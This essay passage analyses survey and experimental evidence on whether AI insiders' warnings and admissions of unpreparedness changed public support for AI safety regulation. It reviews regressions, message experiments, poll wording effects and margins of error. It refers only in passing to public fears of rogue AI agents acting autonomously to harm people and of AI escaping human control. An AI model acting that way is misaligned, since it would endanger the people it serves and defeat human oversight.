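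The main disagreement is over whether a badly enforced rule is better than none. In the economists' model, a badly enforced rule is better because even a corrupt official keeps out people who won't pay a bribe. This may not hold for AI, because the most advanced models come from a few very rich companies, and an agency that could be bought or fooled might keep none of them out. A safety test that every model passes could do harm if people took the pass as proof of safety. A ban is closer to the rule in the model, because an official only has to refuse. So a listener who distrusts both companies and government might reasonably prefer a ban to a testing regime.

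### Trust, risk and regulation in one survey

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, tested both arguments on AI, using a nationally representative survey of 1,099 Americans from May to July 2023. They combined answers into five scores:

- **Perceived risk** averaged agreement with four statements, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm future generations.
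- **Trust in AI companies** averaged three questions: whether people trusted the companies, whether they trusted AI's creators to put safety over profits, and whether they trusted the creators to control all current and future versions of an AI.
- **Trust in government** averaged one question about trust and two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI.
- **Trust in AI technology** covered chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI.
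- **Support for regulation** had two versions. Support for a slowdown covered public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development. Support for bans covered smarter-than-human AI, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI.

An admission such as "we do not yet have a plan" directly concerns whether the creators can control future versions, so it should lower trust in companies as Bullock and colleagues measured it.

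The table gives the results of their regressions, which also controlled for age, gender, income, education, race, politics and exposure to AI. Each number is the difference in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation higher score, holding the other scores constant.

| Score | Slowdown, trust only | Slowdown, trust and risk | Bans, trust only | Bans, trust and risk |
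|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (may be chance) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | Not included | 0.49 | Not included | 0.59 |

Both arguments get some support. People who trusted companies less wanted more regulation, while people who trusted government less wanted less regulation. But perceived risk mattered far more than trust in either. When Bullock and colleagues accounted for perceived risk, the link between distrust of companies and support for a slowdown halved, and the link with support for bans disappeared. They suggest that trust in companies may matter mainly because it affects how risky people think AI is.

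The result for trust in government is more fragile than it looks in the table. Two of the three questions used to measure it are about government's power, which is closer to a belief about efficacy than to trust. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, the link fell to 0.08 for both kinds of policy. Without controls, people who trusted government more were *less* supportive of a slowdown (a correlation of −0.28). This happens because people who trust government also tend to trust companies and AI, and trust in those two is associated with opposing regulation.

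The reversal matters for predicting how an admission would affect support for regulation. The regression result applies to someone who loses trust in government alone. Someone who hears "nobody is ready" may lose trust in everybody at once, and the raw correlation suggests that such people want more regulation.

This evidence comes from a single survey, taken three years before the statements of September 2026. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test causation. Worry may lead people to support a ban, but people who dislike AI for other reasons may also agree with any statement that makes it sound dangerous. The survey measured views on risk and policy in the same way, which may inflate the link between them because some people tend to agree with any survey statement. Two of the questions allow a rough check. Respondents rated their support for regulation to slow AI and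 their opposition to it, both on a seven-point scale. Consistent answers would add up to 8, and the averages, 4.90 and 3.40, add up to 8.30, so the tendency to agree was present but small.

### Adding up the paths

If these links were causal, they could show roughly what an admission would do to support for a slowdown. Suppose it raises a listener's worry by 0.17 standard deviations and lowers her trust in both companies and government by 0.20. (These three shifts are invented, while the multipliers come from the regression.) Her support then changes by:

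- 0.17 × 0.49 = +0.08 through worry
- 0.20 × 0.14 = +0.03 through distrust of companies
- 0.20 × 0.16 = −0.03 through distrust of government

The net gain is 0.08 standard deviations. That would move about three people in a hundred to the supporting side on a question that splits the public evenly, and about two in a hundred on one that 80% already favour.

The net effect would become negative only if the loss through distrust of government exceeded 0.11. That would require the listener's trust in government to fall by about 0.7 standard deviations, roughly as much as the vague sentence lowered trust in a single statistic in van der Bles and colleagues' first experiment. An insider's remark about his own company is unlikely to lower trust in government that much.

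It is easier to get a negative result by removing the gain from worry.

| Listener | Through worry | Through distrust of companies | Through distrust of government | Net change in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet alarmed | +0.08 | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.08 |
| Already alarmed, so no more worried than before | 0 | +0.03 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Already alarmed, and loses twice as much trust in government | 0 | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

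The third listener might be someone who has worried about AI for years and learns from the coverage that the White House's framework has no process for reporting incidents. She now expects less of government, though she is no more afraid of AI than before.

The example leaves out trust in AI technology. If that trust also fell by 0.20, the drop would add about 0.04 to each row, just enough to cancel the loss in the last one. The conclusion that support would rise a little therefore seems fairly safe for most listeners, but only if worry causes support, which would take experiments to establish.

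### Messages that raised worry, support or both

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five short news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. In the two experiments that used a five-point scale, the items on existential risk raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which people still considered more likely than catastrophe.

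Warnings about extinction raise perceived risk without crowding out more familiar worries that might lead people to support safeguards. The team also asked about AI policies and a petition, but the article's main text covers only the effects on perceived risk, so it doesn't show whether the added worry affected people's responses to either.

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of their 2,440 American participants that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group received no date. According to the abstract reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), the three messages combined raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. The nearer dates did not cause more concern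 than the distant one. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing jobs, perhaps because people found it more credible than talk of imminent disruption. An insider who says that disaster could come within a decade may face the same disbelief.

Zhang had found much the same in three earlier experiments, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019). Making people more aware of automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers.

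These null results leave room for an effect on support for AI safeguards. If Menon and Zhang's four groups were of equal size, their study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.13 standard deviations or more on policy support, even with the three messages combined. It would probably have missed the gain of 0.08 in the invented example, which would take about 2,500 people in each of two groups to detect. Also, the policies in their study dealt with unemployment, and people may find it easier to connect a dangerous technology with safety tests than a lost job with a basic income.

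Other experiments have shifted both concern about AI and support for regulating it. In May 2024, researchers had about 3,000 Americans read a definition of AI, either alone or followed by a mock news article about AI's benefits or its dangers, such as lost jobs and surveillance. The article on dangers made people's expectations of AI's impact more negative by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale. It also raised the importance they placed on federal regulation, but by only 0.21 points, about a quarter as much. The article on benefits improved people's expectations without reducing support for regulation. These effects may be exaggerated because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and both article groups ended up about a third smaller than the control group. If this removed impatient readers from the article groups but not from the control group, the groups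 were no longer strictly comparable.

In the environmental experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, a negative text about AI's energy use also shifted perceptions much more than it shifted support for regulation. Worry seems to carry over into support for regulation, but much of the effect is lost.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran the largest of these policy experiments, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI or no statement. The pessimistic politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The balanced politician combined the two messages.

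In the control group, 64% thought politicians should intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The increase in concern about job losses came mostly from people who had been optimistic about AI, which fits the idea that warnings most affect people who aren't yet alarmed. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so they probably paid more attention than people scrolling past a post on X.

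Support for particular policies changed less. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for stronger regulation, redistribution and education. Reading any politician's statement on AI seems to have made people slightly more supportive of government programmes, whatever the politician said about the danger. An admission of unpreparedness may likewise do more to convince people that government should act than to build support for specific policies such as licences for large models.

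The effects also faded. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the groups' policy preferences no longer differed. The researchers point out that Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had fallen in the meantime, which may have overwhelmed the effect of a short text. But insiders' statements will always have to compete with other news.

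### Agreeing with a rule and caring about it

Battiston and colleagues also tested whether people would act, by letting participants choose to support one of three real petitions on Change.org and follow a link to sign it at the end of the survey. The pessimistic statement did not significantly change how many were willing to sign, although it had made more people want politicians to act. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness by about three points. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign a petition and about 3% did.

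Voters can similarly fear AI without ranking it as a top issue. In The Argument magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that a quarter of all voters in this poll thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI highly.

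By subtraction, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be 27% × 6% = 1.6%. The 2% is imprecise because of rounding, but on these figures, people who expect AI to end humanity are hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading political issue.

Someone can rank AI third, behind the cost of living and healthcare, and still care a good deal about it. How likely people consider extinction from AI can also depend on the time frame. In spring 2023, a YouGov poll that set no time limit found that 44% considered it very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults that April and found that 9% thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. Many people may expect AI to end humanity only in the distant future,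 which gives them little reason to vote on it now.

Salience may be the easier of the two to change, because it starts so low. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a commentary from May 2026, notes that AI had not reached Americans' top 20 issues, although in January it had been rising in importance faster than any other. The Argument's Lakshya Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but how badly the Republicans would suffer became clear only after the court had done it. By that reasoning, an actual incident would raise salience more than any statement. The Engagious groups fit that view, since they reacted more strongly to the Hugging Face break-in than to executives' warnings.

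An admission that gives a date and names a specific gap in preparedness could still increase support for regulation. Most voters who believe Hubinger's "within the next decade" timeframe would expect to see the danger in their lifetimes rather than eventually.

### Which safeguards, in which words

Support for safeguards depends heavily on which safeguard the pollster names and what the alternative is. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) illustrates this with a June 2026 poll in which the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about similar policies in several ways. The institute both sponsored and conducted the poll, and the report's title suggests it welcomed evidence of majority support. However, it published the full wording and stated objections or alternatives in most of its questions.

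The table sets some of its results beside those from 2023, in percentages.

| Proposal | What the pollster offered against it | For | Against | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | Nothing (agree or disagree) | 86 | 6 | AI Policy Institute, 2026 |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control | Nothing (agree or disagree) | 82 | 8 | AI Policy Institute, 2026 |
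| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78 | 8 | AI Policy Institute, 2026 |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | Nothing (support or oppose) | 71 | 13 | AI Policy Institute, 2026 |
| Federal national-security testing | Nothing (support or oppose) | 59 | 23 | AI Policy Institute, 2026 |
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63 | 17 | AI Policy Institute, 2026 |
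| Ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | Mandatory safety standards | 21 | 66 | AI Policy Institute, 2026 |
| Pause on some AI research | The view of leaders who opposed it | 51 | 25 | Rethink Priorities, 2023 |
| Pause on some AI research | Varied (three wordings) | 58–61 | 19–23 | YouGov, 2023 |
| A federal agency like the one that approves medicines | Nothing (yes or no) | 70 | 21 | Rethink Priorities, 2023 |

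An off switch is popular partly because pollsters asked about it without mentioning any downsides. They didn't ask these voters whether they would still want the switch if it delayed new medicines or let a Chinese company get ahead.

Support for banning more powerful AI falls from 63% to 21% when the alternative changes from no regulation to mandatory standards. The institute found a similar drop for local data centres, which 57% would ban if the alternative was allowing them without AI rules, but only 38% if it was allowing them with guardrails. A headline that "63% of voters want to ban more powerful AI" would be accurate but misleading, since most of those voters would accept mandatory standards instead.

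The pause question shows a smaller effect. Rethink Priorities told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause and that others disagreed. One YouGov version mentioned more than a thousand signatories. Support in the Rethink Priorities poll was 7 to 10 points lower than in YouGov's polls, which Rethink Priorities thinks may be due to its more neutral wording. Mentioning the disagreement probably doesn't explain the gap by itself, since one YouGov version also mentioned opposition and still found 60% support. The polls also used different samples.

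Rethink Priorities found that worry and an expectation of extinction within 50 years were both associated with support for a pause, but neither was reliably associated with support for a regulator. Roniger's experiment also found an association between fear and support for a pause. An admission that mainly frightens people may therefore increase support for a pause more than support for a regulator.

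The most important wording for insiders is probably "until companies can demonstrate control". Most voters who agree with that statement may think of it as a sensible precaution for the distant future. But if Hubinger is right that there is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, the condition isn't met, and the statement amounts to a halt on building it. In the same poll, 66% preferred standards to a ban on anything more powerful than today's systems. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because AI can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. But after an insider's admission, people who hold both views would have to choose. They could conclude that companies must stop short of superintelligence, or decide that they hadn't meant the condition so literally. A pollster could find out which by asking the question again after showing voters the admission.

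### Wanting rules from a government one doubts

Most Americans doubt that US government policy will make sure AI is used appropriately. In a May 2026 CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,064 adults, 6% said it certainly would, 26% said it probably would, 47% said it probably would not, and 20% said it certainly would not (CBS News, 2026).

People did not think much better of AI companies. In the same poll, 78% thought the companies were encouraging the use of AI to gain power, and 78% thought they were doing so to replace human workers. But 71% also thought the companies wanted to make scientific and medical advances. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that people who doubted government policy were especially likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

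In one poll, 67% of adults doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. A month later, 78% of likely voters polled by the AI Policy Institute chose mandatory standards over no regulation, so doubt does not seem to strongly reduce support for rules. If both polls described the same public, at least 45% of people (78 + 67 − 100) would want standards despite this doubt. The figure is only a rough minimum because the polls covered different groups. It fits Aghion and colleagues' argument that people prefer a bad regulator to none.

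CBS News found that 80% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. If distrust of government reduces support for regulation, Democrats should be less supportive than Republicans, other things being equal. But the AI Policy Institute found nearly equal support, with 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans choosing standards over no regulation. Democrats may favour regulation more in general, which could hide some of the effect of doubt. They may also have been judging the current administration while imagining that a later one would enforce the standards.

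Doubt could still affect which rules people want, since someone who believes an insider's admission but expects nothing from Washington can turn to a state legislature. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, but only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Half wanted to let states act until Congress does, and another 20% wanted states to set their own rules indefinitely.

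## Public opinion before and after the warnings of September 2026

Most Americans wanted rules on AI before September 2026. To find out whether the insiders' statements that month made them want rules more, pollsters can only compare the public before 8 September with the public afterwards. Anyone could hear about Coxon and Hubinger in the same week, so there is no unexposed group. September is therefore only loosely a natural experiment, meaning an event that researchers didn't arrange but that reaches some people and misses others who are otherwise similar.

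When something unexpected happens during a poll, researchers can make a sharper comparison, between people interviewed just before it and people interviewed just after. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) used a design that would have suited this, dividing its summer survey of 1,320 adults into two samples and interviewing one in late June and the other in mid-July. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the days around 8 September.

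### A hundred million views

Lichtenberg counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-related exit or mass statement from the leading AI companies since 2023, and several of the earlier speakers were better known than Coxon. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI a year later, and his post complaining that the company had put new products ahead of safety drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and the resignation post drew about a million views in 48 hours. Coxon's 100 million views are about 16 times Leike's total and 100 times Sharma's 48-hour count.

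Views are a poor guide to how many people a message reached. X counts a view each time a post appears on somebody's screen, so one person can account for several, and many of Coxon's readers lived outside the United States. To use invented figures, if 40 million people saw the post and half of them were American adults, then about one American adult in 13 saw it. Most of the rest would have heard of it from news reporters, who had more reason to repeat the talk of extinction than Hubinger's sentence about the missing plan.

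Politicians reacted to the warnings before pollsters could measure public opinion. Within roughly 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on his bill for a pause. Lichtenberg found no such quick bipartisan response after the earlier warnings. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called for mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

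On 29 September, President Trump announced that AI companies would regulate themselves through voluntary measures, such as third-party safety assessments, instead of facing new federal rules. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, also states that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to slow development of the most advanced models.

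This makes the later polls harder to interpret. Someone interviewed on 20 September may have been reacting to Cruz or Sanders without knowing who Hubinger was. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, even a politician's optimistic statement about AI slightly raised support for government programmes.

### How much change a poll can detect

A poll of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about 2.2 points, which means that 95 times in 100 the result will fall within 2.2 points of the true share. When researchers compare two such polls, they have to allow for the error in both:

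√(2.2² + 2.2²) = 3.1

Any change smaller than about 3 points could therefore be due to chance. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population, and the more uneven these weights are, the wider the margin of error becomes. In the May poll by CBS News (2026), weights from 0.1 to 5.0 raised the margin from 2.2 points to 2.7. The margin for a change between two such polls is 3.8 points. For two polls with margins of 3.5 points each, it is about 5.

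These margins are large compared with the effects in earlier experiments. In Battiston and colleagues' study, reading a pessimistic politician's statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points. If an insider's admission had the same effect and half the public heard about it, a national poll would show a rise of about 3.4 points. A comparison of two CBS polls could easily miss that, and a smaller effect or audience would be even harder to detect.

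Interviewing the same people twice measures change more precisely than interviewing two separate samples. Of the adults Annenberg interviewed in the summer, 1,241 had also taken part in its February–March survey. People with unusual views mostly still have them a few months later, so much of the sampling error cancels out. With Annenberg's weighting, two separate samples of 1,241 would have a margin of error for change of about 5.1 points. If people's answers in the two surveys had a correlation of 0.6 (an invented figure), interviewing the same people twice would reduce that margin to 5.1 × √(1 − 0.6), or 3.2 points.

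### Opinion before September

The public had been turning against AI for at least a year. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of respondents who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share expecting it to cut jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and the share who said that government wasn't doing enough to regulate it rose from 69% to 74%.

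Gallup found a similar reversal, as attitudes toward AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, especially among young adults. According to Semafor's report on the same survey, nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, as did nearly half of those aged 18 to 29. In February, majorities told Pew Research Center (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly, and 58% told YouGov (2026) that they trusted AI little or not at all.

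Demand for rules was also high before the insiders spoke. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May survey of registered voters in which 40% thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% very urgent. The June polls by Verasight and the AI Policy Institute found distrust of rules that companies proposed for themselves, and large majorities who preferred mandatory standards to no regulation.

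A poll showing that most Americans in late September feared AI and wanted it regulated is almost no evidence that the insiders' warnings had any influence, since a similar poll in May would have shown much the same. A sudden shift from the existing trend would be useful evidence.

### What the later polls found

Ten days after Coxon's posts, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) reported that most people in its poll wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it, and that most Americans worried about models acting on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September and offered four options for the pace of AI development. A slowdown was the most popular, with 47%, and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

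Support for rules was higher still. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% backed requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Mentioning a slowdown makes the question more demanding, though less so for people who already want slower development. In the same poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but respondents did not have to choose between that and safety.

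Polls by other organisations also found broad support for government oversight of AI. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports that most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos survey wanted new regulations and thought neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

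Comparing results from different pollsters can easily suggest a surge that didn't happen. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of 1,502 registered voters said in September that AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, an AP-NORC poll found 64%. But the first poll surveyed registered voters, while the second surveyed all adults. The first was also commissioned by a group launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Any of these differences, or the wording of the questions, could explain the 14-point gap.

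Polls about extinction differ even more:

| Pollster or report | When | What people were asked about | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Early 2026 | Concern that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| Common Dreams | Mid-September 2026 | Fear that AI could end humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Late September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

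The later questions in the table are the easiest to agree with, which may explain some of the apparent jump in public fear in September. People can be somewhat concerned that something "could potentially threaten" human survival and still think extinction very unlikely. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk, and Landymore covered a Politico poll under a headline about most Americans being terrified. Both reports appeared within three days of the Common Dreams article, and some or all of the three may describe a single survey, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

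### Questions that pollsters repeated

Only identical questions from the same pollster can show change, and few were asked both before and after September 2026. The clearest comparisons come from Quinnipiac, which asked its questions six months apart, and from a YouGov question about the end of humanity, first asked more than three years earlier.

| Question | 2023 | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
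|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | – | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| Would oppose a data centre in their community (Quinnipiac) | – | – | 65% | 72% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% | – | – | 61% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% | – | – | 44% |

On Quinnipiac's question about harm, the public did not become more negative between March and September. The negative share fell by two points, well within the margin of error of about 5 points. Had it kept rising as fast as in the previous year, it would have reached about 61% by September, which could suggest that something held it down. But opinion trends often level off by themselves, and two earlier readings are too few to project from.

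The question is also about day-to-day life, which is quite different from what Hubinger described. Someone can believe that nobody knows how to align superintelligence and still expect a chatbot to help with her tax return. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the admissions had no effect, and pollsters who want to measure any effect probably need to ask about control.

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, up 19 points from 2023, while the figure for conservatives had hardly changed. The change among liberals is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could have happened at any time in those three years.

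If people were simply learning that the experts had no plan, both liberals and conservatives should have become more worried, not just one group, unless conservatives discounted the speakers. Conservatives in the Engagious groups did find executives' warnings unconvincing in July. A simpler explanation is that liberals distrust a technology that a Republican president is promoting. AP-NORC found that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Other polls from the period show similar gaps between the parties. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans saw AI's risks as very serious in a poll of 18 to 21 September. About three-quarters of Democrats in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

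The most famous AI warnings of 2023 evidently didn't produce a lasting rise in public concern. On 3 April, 46% of 20,810 adults were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). In May, Hinton left Google and the heads of several AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. When YouGov put the same question to 1,989 adults on 20 November, 43% were concerned, and the share who weren't concerned at all had risen from 17% to 23%. The polls were nearly eight months apart, so they would have missed a rise that lasted only a few weeks.

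In the week of the warnings, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Britain is a useful comparison because the same statements reached people there without the American midterm campaign or Trump's deal with the companies. A rise in worry in both countries would make a purely American explanation less likely, but it would not separate the effect of the insiders' statements from that of the break-in news, which also reached British readers.

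### Other things that happened

The Hugging Face break-in in July is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Any change in opinion since March could be a response to it. The break-in and the warnings were also connected, because the July letter, Ball's remarks about incident reporting and some of the September alarm all came after it. Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", and Claims Journal attributes the new pressure on Trump to a series of security breaches.

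One poll result suggests the break-in didn't dominate people's thinking. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm, which is the danger the insiders' admissions concern. The second figure would probably be higher if the break-in or the admissions had persuaded the public that loss of control is the main problem, but the June figure is unknown.

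To separate the two causes, researchers would need one poll from August, after the break-in and before the resignations, and another from late September. Even then, the break-in would have made people readier to believe Coxon. If the statements changed opinion only because of the break-in, both would be causes, and assigning each a share of the change would mean little.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 might also have moved opinion, because a more capable model shows its users how fast AI is improving. That should mostly affect people who use AI a lot, so a pollster could compare them with people who never use it. If support for safeguards rose by the same amount in both groups, the news would more likely be the cause than the release.

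The evidence for **opposition to data centres** is stronger. Lichtenberg cites Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup, which all found majorities turning against data centres in February and March 2026. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov poll later both found at least 71% opposed to a local data centre, more than opposed a nuclear plant. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict building.

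The only change in Quinnipiac's published comparisons that is larger than chance would normally produce is the rise from 65% to 72% on its data-centre question, which has the least to do with alignment. Insiders may have turned some people against data centres by frightening them about what companies would run there, but Bloomberg's report attributes the backlash to electricity prices, which seems the likelier reason for most of it. The industry was already unpopular when Coxon posted, which would help explain why his warning spread so much further than Hinton's. In May 2023, as Lichtenberg points out, data centres weren't a political issue, and ChatGPT was five months old.

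**An availability cascade** could have magnified any of these. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it, so that others hear it more often too. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. A cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so the 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon was more right than Sharma. The trigger may even have been trivial, such as the hour at which Coxon posted or which large accounts shared his post first.

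A cascade may be how the admissions reached people, so the two explanations are compatible. But if repetition caused any rise in worry, the content of Hubinger's reply mattered little, and another insider who calmly says there is no plan can't expect the same result. Pollsters could test this by asking people what they remember. Respondents who recalled only that AI might kill everyone would have absorbed the warning without the admission. A cascade should also weaken once people stop repeating the claim, but polls from the first month are too early to show this. The fictitious politicians' effect on policy preferences had disappeared after a couple of months.

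The October polls may also reflect events other than the warnings. Reuters/Ipsos and AP-NORC published their polls after Trump's agreement with the companies on 29 September, whereas Quinnipiac finished interviewing two days before it. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who took part in the AP-NORC poll, complained that the government was going to "allow these companies to do whatever they want". Respondents who shared her view might have been reacting to the White House rather than to the laboratories. Candidates from both parties were also campaigning against AI expansion before the midterm elections.

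### Trust, fatalism and support

If insiders' admissions had the effects the experiments suggest, trust in companies should have fallen while support for rules held steady or rose, and the main danger would have been fatalism. No single poll tracked trust, support and fatalism, so the polls can't confirm that the three moved together.

Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. Its published trends include no earlier results for that question, so they don't show whether trust had fallen. The most similar question with earlier results asked whether the people leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. The share saying they don't rose from 37% to 47% between April 2025 and March 2026, before the September warnings.

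Trust in government is just as difficult to track. In CBS News' May poll, 67% doubted that government policy would make sure people use AI appropriately. In AP-NORC's October poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's record on AI. The matching numbers are a coincidence, since CBS News asked for a prediction about policy and AP-NORC asked for a judgment of one politician.

No pollster seems to have asked about fatalism directly. The plainest example came from Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who told the AP that he worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. "It's going to evolve." He could have meant that nobody can steer the technology or just that a truck driver can't, and only the first is fatalism about AI itself. The answers on pace in Quinnipiac's poll are mildly reassuring, with 77% choosing slowing or stopping, although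 a fatalist could also say companies should slow down without expecting them to.

Support had little room to rise. If 80% of the public already favoured mandatory standards in August and the admissions then won over a fifth of the rest, support would rise to 84%. At that level, the margin for change between two polls of Quinnipiac's size is about 4 points, so even that much persuasion could be mistaken for chance variation. High support in late September is compatible with an effect of that size and with no effect.

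Measures of intensity and priority had more room to rise. In May, 40% called regulation extremely urgent, so that share could have grown by tens of points. Few voters ranked AI among their top issues in The Argument's early-summer poll, so salience could have risen even more. In the September survey that Gold describes, AI came last of 13 issues that voters cared about. Gold dates the survey only to "this month", so some interviews may have taken place before 8 September, but the result does not suggest that the most widely seen warning in the field's history had made AI a priority for voters.

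### An audience surveyed twice

Six months of other news, such as stories about data centres or new models, could have affected the national polls' results. The survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 avoids that problem because attendees answered the same questions about existential risk before and after the talk. The researchers matched the two sets of answers for 89 people, so they could measure how much each person's answers changed instead of comparing two different groups.

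Matching partly makes up for the small sample. With 89 people, chance alone could move the average change by about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, so a shift in opinion would have to be at least moderate to stand out.

Self-selection is the more serious limit, and it could distort the result in either direction. People who attend an evening talk on human extinction may already be worried, so their views could shift only a little. Or they may be unusually willing to listen, and the talk would persuade them more than the same argument would persuade a random voter who saw it between two advertisements on X. The researchers could match only those who filled in both questionnaires. If sceptics left early or skipped the second one, the remaining 89 would look more persuaded than the whole audience was. People who have just answered a question about the size of a risk may also guess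 what the researchers hope to see when they are asked again.

A survey of a Harvard audience can show how that audience reacts, but it is a poor guide to how an insider's admission affects the country, since the public didn't choose to hear Hubinger and most people probably met his words as a line in a news story. At the next such event, researchers could randomly give half the audience the questionnaire at the door and the other half the same questionnaire at the end. Nobody would answer twice, and the two halves would differ systematically only in whether they had heard the talk, though everyone surveyed would still have chosen to come.
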